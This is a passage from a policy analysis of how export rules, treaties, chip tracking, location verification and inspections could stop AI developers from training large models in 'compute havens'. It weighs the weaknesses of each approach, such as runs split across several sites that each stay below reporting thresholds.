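The checks will be hardest where several companies stand between the chips and the user, as in the Speedmatrix case. A seller to Speedmatrix would have had to ask it who rented the computing and rely on its answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask their customers for this information.

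### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the covered company uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses the next video on a social media site or suggests products in an online shop. The exporter must report the company's name, the TPP provided and the checks it carried out. BIS provides filing instructions through its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* and warns that they may change.

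The exception does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software, or recommenders that incorporate such models. ByteDance could use a foreign datacenter without a licence to rank TikTok videos, but would need one to train its chatbot there. If its ranking software began to use a language model to analyse the videos, ByteDance might lose the exception.

Here the datacenter control depends on both who rents the chips and what they compute. A safety regulator would need to know much the same thing about their use, and BIS relies on the companies' own account of it. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and their electricity use would not reliably show which they were doing.

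### Linked datacenters

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Brazil, and trains one model on all of them:

500 × 15,832 ≈ 7.9 million TPP at each site

2 × 7.9 million ≈ 15.8 million TPP together

Neither site exceeds 12 million TPP alone, but the pair does if they count as linked datacenters. A seller that knows this then needs a licence to send chips to either site.

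WilmerHale describes linked datacenters as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". According to the National Law Review commentary, they include "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". None of the law firms' accounts mentions a minimum link speed or a maximum distance. A low-communication training run split between Malaysia and Brazil would have been outside Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster, which required fast links inside a single datacenter.

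Sites using DiLoCo seem to count as a unified whole, because they train one model and regularly merge their results, and A&O Shearman's summary includes facilities that "share workloads or balance resources". A lawyer for the Chinese company might argue that they don't count, because each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and some versions of DiLoCo can continue if the other site disappears, but this argument seems weak.

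It is less clear who has to do the linking. The clearest case is a cloud provider that moves jobs between its own datacenters. In the example, the Malaysian and Brazilian operators may never have heard of each other, and only the customer's software connects their chips. Holland & Knight describe linked sites as connected by networking infrastructure so that they operate as a single pooled resource. The two sites operate that way for this customer, but the operators could argue that they did not pool anything themselves. BIS could clarify this when it revises the rule after the comment period.

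A seller would also have to know about the link. "Knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately avoiding the subject is no defence. If one provider runs both sites, the seller can ask that provider about the link. If one seller supplies both operators, the same Chinese name will appear in two sets of customer checks, and the seller ought to ask why. But if each operator has its own supplier, each supplier sees a customer with 7.9 million TPP, which is allowed, and neither sees the total.

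Networking equipment will not reveal much about whether a training run is split across sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes how Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join datacenters in different buildings and regions, because the largest clusters have outgrown single sites. Fast links between datacenters are therefore becoming common, and a low-communication run does not need special links.

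The most useful check would be to ask the customer, which knows whether the sites are linked. A seller could require each operator to get a written statement from its covered customers about whether they are training the same model elsewhere. The rule appears to support this, because it is a red flag if a datacenter withholds information "sufficient to verify compliance" with the control, and the control includes linked sites. A customer could still lie, and Gigabyte's experience in Malaysia shows that a written promise may offer little assurance.

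BIS can also act on its own information. WilmerHale notes a provision that allows BIS to notify a company that particular shipments need a licence. If American intelligence found that the two sites were training one model, BIS could notify both suppliers, and neither could then claim ignorance.

Large runs would be hard to hide this way even if BIS never found a link. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so a Chinese developer would need at least 39 sites below the threshold, each with a contract and an ownership check. The pair in the example is easier to miss, but its 1,000 chips would perform only about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, a third of the EU threshold.

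### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. According to another National Law Review article (2026), BIS will decide applications based on American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's own export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement.

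A buyer's chances of getting a licence therefore depend partly on its government, which gives the five governments a reason to cooperate. They are in a worse position than Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, where BIS applies a presumption of approval.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity, and the date. If the Californian developer put 22,000 H100s in Johor, BIS would know within weeks of the shipment how many had arrived and who owned them, but not what the chips were being used to train.

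The exemption also favours American cloud companies over local operators, which have to wait for a decision. That could help a safety regulator, which can reach American operators more easily. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that President Trump recently talked about possibly restricting American companies' datacenters abroad, but it is unclear whether this will become policy.

### What a tolerant host risks

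The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Legal 500 lists the possible responses as import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower export control status for the country, and Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

These measures would harm a country to very different degrees. A new licence requirement would put it in the same position as the five, and the Secretary of Commerce can already impose one. A lower status could affect many goods besides chips, just as the Emirates' promotion in July made many military and industrial goods easier to buy. Import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to computing, and a country that sells a lot to the United States might lose far more from them than its datacenters earn. A listing applies to particular companies, and the government can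 avoid most of the damage by disowning them, as Malaysia did with Megaspeed.

The threats are vague, however. BIS "may consider" these measures, and the accounts of the rule give no test for when a country has tolerated evasion. A government that tries to stop evasion with few inspectors could look tolerant. Another could look compliant by passing a strict law it never enforces, much as some tax havens signed treaties with one another to reach their quota of 12. The vagueness may still help Washington, because nervous lenders do not wait for a formal finding.

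These threats apply only to hosts that help with the evasion of export controls or fail to stop it. They don't cover a host that keeps Chinese customers below the threshold and answers BIS's questions, even if it never asks anyone about training.

### Doubts about the legal authority

BIS gets its export powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts whether the act allows everything in the rule, which appears to regulate a service that non-American companies provide to other non-American companies. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through the cloud. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority and has not passed it. An operator that challenged the rule could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power.

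BIS can point out that the rule formally controls chips, not services. It requires a licence to export or transfer hardware when the exporter knows of a prohibited use, and export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use a product. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls".

That answer is strongest for new shipments. It is weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian datacenter for two years, where the only change is a new customer logging in, and weaker still for the operators that BIS expects to apply within 90 days, because their customers have not changed. The licence requirement for the five countries looks legally safer because it covers physical shipments, so Washington would keep much of its influence over those countries even if a court struck down the datacenter control.

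### Chips outside American control

The rule covers only chips subject to American export law. These include nearly all the leading ones, because the law applies to many chips made abroad with American technology. The chips remain covered when a foreign company builds them into its own servers. A foreign manufacturer can often ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a product's value, but not if it knows that the chips will go to a prohibited datacenter.

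The same rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured at foreign factories. The main gap is chips that China makes at home. In its 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS claims some authority over those too. But Huawei is unlikely to collect ownership checks for BIS, and the United States does not supply these chips, so it cannot cut them off.

### Which developers the rule reaches

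The rule does far more to stop Chinese companies from renting chips than to stop compute havens. Suppose four developers each want to buy 22,000 H100s for their own site in Johor:

| Developer | Datacenter control | Licence for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The Californian developer | Does not apply | Not needed; the exporter files monthly reports |
| A French company | Does not apply | Needed, decided case by case |
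| The local company | Does not apply | Needed, decided case by case |
| A Chinese company | Applies | Needed; probably decided case by case for H100s, but normally refused for faster chips |

The datacenter control makes no difference to the first three, even if they are in Johor to avoid telling a safety regulator about the run. BIS could ask the French company or the local one about its plans before granting a licence, but model safety is not one of the grounds for its decision. In India, neither company would need a country licence.

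The datacenter control could apply to the local company because of its partners. The preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, extends the control to a customer from elsewhere that is "participating in the training of SI models for" a covered company. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI.) If the local company provided one site of a split training run for a Chinese partner, the datacenter could need a licence even though no Chinese company had rented anything there.

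The preamble also mentions customers that provide models to covered companies, but it is unclear how broadly this applies. If the Californian developer trained a model in Johor and later sold access to a business in Shanghai, the Johor site could, on a literal reading, count as computing for a Chinese company. Publishing the weights would raise a similar question, since anyone in China could download them. BIS probably did not intend to cover every chatbot subscription, but a cautious operator will want this clarified before it signs a contract.

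Safety regulators may benefit indirectly from the ownership checks. An operator that wants new American chips now has a commercial reason to find out who its customers are and who owns them, even if local law never required it to. But the information goes to chip sellers and BIS, and an American or European developer can pass the checks by truthfully stating who owns it, without mentioning the model it is training.

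## Closing havens by agreement, chip tracking and inspection

The November 2026 rule depends on who the customer is, so an American or European developer can train in a compute haven without breaking it. Closing the haven to everyone would require a rule that applies regardless of the customer's nationality. Several proposals would do this, and most of them could work in a country whose government wants to help. A harder case is a *reluctant host*, a country whose government neither asks about training nor lets foreigners ask. Suppose the local company from the earlier examples rents 22,000 H100s there, in a locally owned datacenter, for half of its run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and does the other half in a neighbouring country.

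### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries' oversight of AI by auditing governments, not companies. Members would ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

Aviation already has a similar system. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues would go further by making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would risk its own certificate.

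Losing access to new chips would hurt the reluctant host only slowly, because its existing 22,000 would keep working. The import ban could take effect at once, but its cost would depend on what the country exports. A country that exports electronics containing AI software could lose far more than its datacenters earn, while a soybean exporter would lose very little. Customs officers would also struggle to tell where a model came from. The treaty would need to say whether a model trained partly in an uncertified country counts as coming from there, perhaps by using the diffusion rule's phrase "in whole or in part".

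Some governments might pass a reporting law and never enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force checks for this in banking by evaluating whether officials enforce the rules, and an AI certifier would have to do the same. Even a good certifier would miss some training, because the proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence, so a government agency with its own chips could be exempt.

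Much depends on whether the United States joins. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI countries would have begun to regulate development at home, but the United States still has no federal law requiring developers to report large training runs. If it stayed out, the reluctant host could keep buying Nvidia's chips. Members would also have to ban American AI products as uncertified, which few governments would do. They would more likely exempt them, as the countries behind the global minimum tax did for American companies.

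If China stayed out instead, the members could still withhold the best chips, but the host could buy Chinese ones and sell its models to Chinese customers. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the system and expand it later. Such a group would put some pressure on hosts that trade with it, but probably not enough unless it included the country that controls the chips.

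### A treaty that limits training itself

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Covenant-72B, the volunteer run described earlier, would have needed approval, and the local company's run would be illegal wherever it took place.

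The treaty deals with split training runs by controlling small sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. On the earlier assumptions, the time they would need to reach the ban is:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

But a developer could combine several such sites. Rahman estimates that $1.6 million of hardware, spread across sites too small to require registration, could pass 10^24 FLOP within two years if the chips use a faster, 8-bit number format. Reaching 10^26 FLOP this way would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one from an efficient single-site run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 16-chip limit therefore seems better at preventing very large hidden runs than at enforcing the treaty's own ban. Rahman recommends registering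 clusters by their memory as well as their speed, because memory limits the size of model that a site can train.

A small host country would have to find its existing chips, move larger groups of them into monitored buildings and, at first, give inspectors continuing physical access. A university with three eight-chip servers in one room would be over the limit. That room would draw about 31 kilowatts, half as much as the average illegal cryptocurrency mining site that Iran seized, so the government could not rely on satellites or the electricity company to find it.

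Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, the coalition could impose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt dangerous projects. A host that could defy the United States with China's support would find it much harder to defy both. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty. The agreement also depends on the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from stopping.

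### Six ways to check compliance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six kinds of evidence, or "layers", that inspectors could use to check compliance without stealing the developer's model. The layers are for work that uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm both that known datacenters are doing what their operators declare and that nobody has hidden another datacenter.

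| Layer | How it works | What a small host would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Replacing chips that lack secure features |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Foreign-approved devices in its server rooms |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate the total computing, and secure machines repeat parts of the declared work | Meters on site and access to a trusted cluster |
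| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Protection for staff who talk to outsiders |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Visits, and staff who are free to answer |
| National intelligence | Foreign agencies collect their own information | Nothing, since they don't ask |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in the results, because anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once. The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Developers could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. Ansari also finds that the tools most needed for treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

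The reluctant host could refuse nearly everything in the table. Outsiders would have to rely on intelligence, any staff willing to talk, and what they could observe from a distance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using infrared images, energy use data and customs records. These would probably be enough to find the 29-megawatt datacenter, which gives off a lot of heat and received 22,000 chips from abroad. They would not show whether it was training a model or running one.

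### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring one in which every chip has a unique number. A registry with regular location updates might have revealed the Shanghai rack's departure from Malaysia before journalists found its serial numbers.

The updates could come from the chips themselves. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judges this the most promising method. Satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a datacenter's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*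 points out. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the timing method on H100s.

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the signal has covered at most:

10 × 200 km = 2,000 km there and back, or 1,000 km each way

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay. An owner could slow the reply to make a chip look farther away, but couldn't make it look closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The proof depends on the key staying secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it.

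Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. But it only places the chip within 1,000 km, an area that includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and part of southern Thailand, so the check can't determine which country the chip is in. Even a reply within 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 km, could come from Singapore, Johor or the nearest Indonesian islands. The method works much better in Iceland. A reply to a server in Reykjavik within 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km, and no other country is that close.

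Several servers can narrow the area, but somebody has to install and protect them. *ai compute governance verifying ai chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more cautious assumption that network delays are six times the minimum for light in fibre. On that assumption, a server that required a reply within 6 milliseconds would have to be within 100 km of the chip. The post acknowledges that trusted sites that close may be hard to find, especially in places prone to smuggling.

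Location checks are designed to catch chips that have moved. The reluctant host's chips are where their owner says they are, so they would pass. The owner could also disconnect them from the servers. A regulator would then know that 22,000 chips had stopped responding, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone moved or misused them.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

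The Chip Security Act would make tracking a condition of exporting advanced American chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

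A measure before the US Congress would direct the Department of Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to put the measure in the final defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has yet to pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

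That requirement could be looser than it sounds. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have accepted landmark servers, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) first requires officials to assess which mechanisms would work.

Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use its own software, Fleet Intelligence. In November it reportedly made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the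 United States.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends Nvidia data about the chips. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the program can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The H100 belongs to an older generation, so the local company's chips would not get this check. Nvidia has given no start date and has not said exactly how it will determine locations during American audits.

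The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. OpenAI and its partners plan about as many for Narvik alone. Nvidia also intends to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has announced no penalties for those who refuse. The requirement specifies neoclouds, so a government agency or a company that uses its own chips may not have to install anything. Still, the requirement weakens one of the industry's objections. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), but the largest supplier is now making its customers use one.

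### Shared customer records

Operators' billing records can show who rents a chip, which a registry can't. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud provider can divide the work among others or take it to another country. Egan and Heim's scheme for customer checks includes early warnings when a customer's compute use reaches fractions of the legal threshold. These warnings don't require access to the customer's data or code.

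An early warning could expose the local company without the reluctant host's help. The company's site in the neighbouring country performs 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If providers there warned their government when a customer reached half of a 10^26 FLOP threshold, the company would trigger the warning about two-thirds of the way through the run.

If the company instead used four equal sites, each would perform only 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the warning level. The providers would then need to compare records:

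3 × 3.75 × 10^25 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Three cooperating countries would together see enough compute to exceed the full threshold, even if the fourth told them nothing. Two would together see 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a warning but not for a report.

The comparison would work only if providers could tell when different subsidiaries belonged to the same customer. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule should help. Providers would not want to reveal their best customers to each other, so a regulator or neutral body would have to receive the totals. It would need to know the customer's owner, the chip-hours and the dates, but not what the model was learning.

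### Whistleblowers and inspections

Whistleblowers in the reluctant host country could supply the missing information. A run on 22,000 chips needs engineers, technicians and accountants, and any of them might talk. Iran found more illegal cryptocurrency mines through public tips than through its own inspections, and those were far smaller operations.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward and legally protect people who report export violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026, and WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) lists it as awaiting action in the House. But the local company's run may not violate any export rule, and its staff would then have nothing to report under the Act. A scheme for compute havens would also have to reward reports of undeclared training.

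Rewards also do little to persuade someone who fears arrest. A technician in the reluctant host could lose a job or go to prison before any money arrived, and a foreign law can't do much to protect them there. Baker and colleagues note that success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A commercial run with staff from several countries is therefore more exposed than one inside a security agency.

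A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it quickly. The investigation of Megaspeed took far longer than a 100-day training run would. Since an operator can switch chips to other work within a day, inspectors who give even a week's notice may find nothing unusual unless the operator has kept logs that it can't alter.

The logs matter because the signs of training are not fully reliable. Ansari cites experiments in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power and network use. The operators in those experiments cooperated, and accuracy falls when a customer divides the work among providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate attempts to disguise training.

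A reluctant host can turn inspectors away. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can handle this as nuclear agreements do, by making refusal itself a violation and letting other countries presume that the host is hiding something. Those countries can then withhold chips or trade without first proving what was in the building. This works only if the host joined the treaty or needs something from its members, so inspections depend on the same incentives as certification.

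Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting alongside the limits on clusters' speed and memory. Forensic accounting may be especially useful when a host country is reluctant to cooperate, because payments for roughly $700 million of chips would usually pass through banks in other countries.

### Objections from host countries and suppliers

Host countries would object most to foreign control over their machines. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether other countries could accept an American power to track chips and shut them down remotely. As Eastland describes it, the Chip Security Act provides only for tracking or inventory checks. But IAPS expects that regulators could one day lock chips remotely. A government that runs its hospitals on those chips would have good reason to refuse such control.

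Countries might accept an international body more easily than an American one, but it would have to decide whom to trust with inspections. Trager and colleagues would leave them to each country's own regulator, partly to protect companies' secrets. This respects sovereignty, but it relies on the national regulator even in a reluctant host, where that regulator isn't checking. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors direct access, under a council that would initially have only two members, the United States and China, which could change the rules that all other countries have to follow.

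The cost to poorer hosts depends mostly on how many chips a site can have before the rules apply. A rule for sites with thousands of chips would give Paraguay almost nothing to inspect today. The 16-chip limit would be much more expensive, and the expense would fall on universities and small companies that could never train a dangerous model by themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body could monitor companies directly for any state that wanted this, so small governments wouldn't have to hire their own experts.

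The chip suppliers' objection to the diffusion rule, that customers would turn to Chinese chips, also applies to tracking. The Townhall column, by a former congressman, compares tracking with the satellite controls he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded to those controls by selling satellites with no American parts. The column adds, without giving a source, that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure suggests that the supply of Chinese chips is growing, but those chips went to Chinese buyers, so it doesn't show that a host in Africa or Southeast Asia could get them in large numbers.

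The objection is stronger against a law that covers only American chips than against a treaty that includes China, because the treaty would put Huawei's chips under the same limits. It also applies more to chip tracking than to a market ban, since a member country can refuse a product no matter which chips its developer used.

The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller objects more broadly that controlling compute to govern AI would ultimately mean controlling all distributed computing, because AI runs on the same machines and networks as everything else. That seems exaggerated for a rule on sites with 10,000 or more advanced chips, since such a rule would not affect nearly all the world's computers. It is much closer to the truth for a treaty that registers 17 chips in a university and also restricts research. Low-communication training strengthens the objection, because the better it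 works across small sites, the lower regulators have to set the limit.
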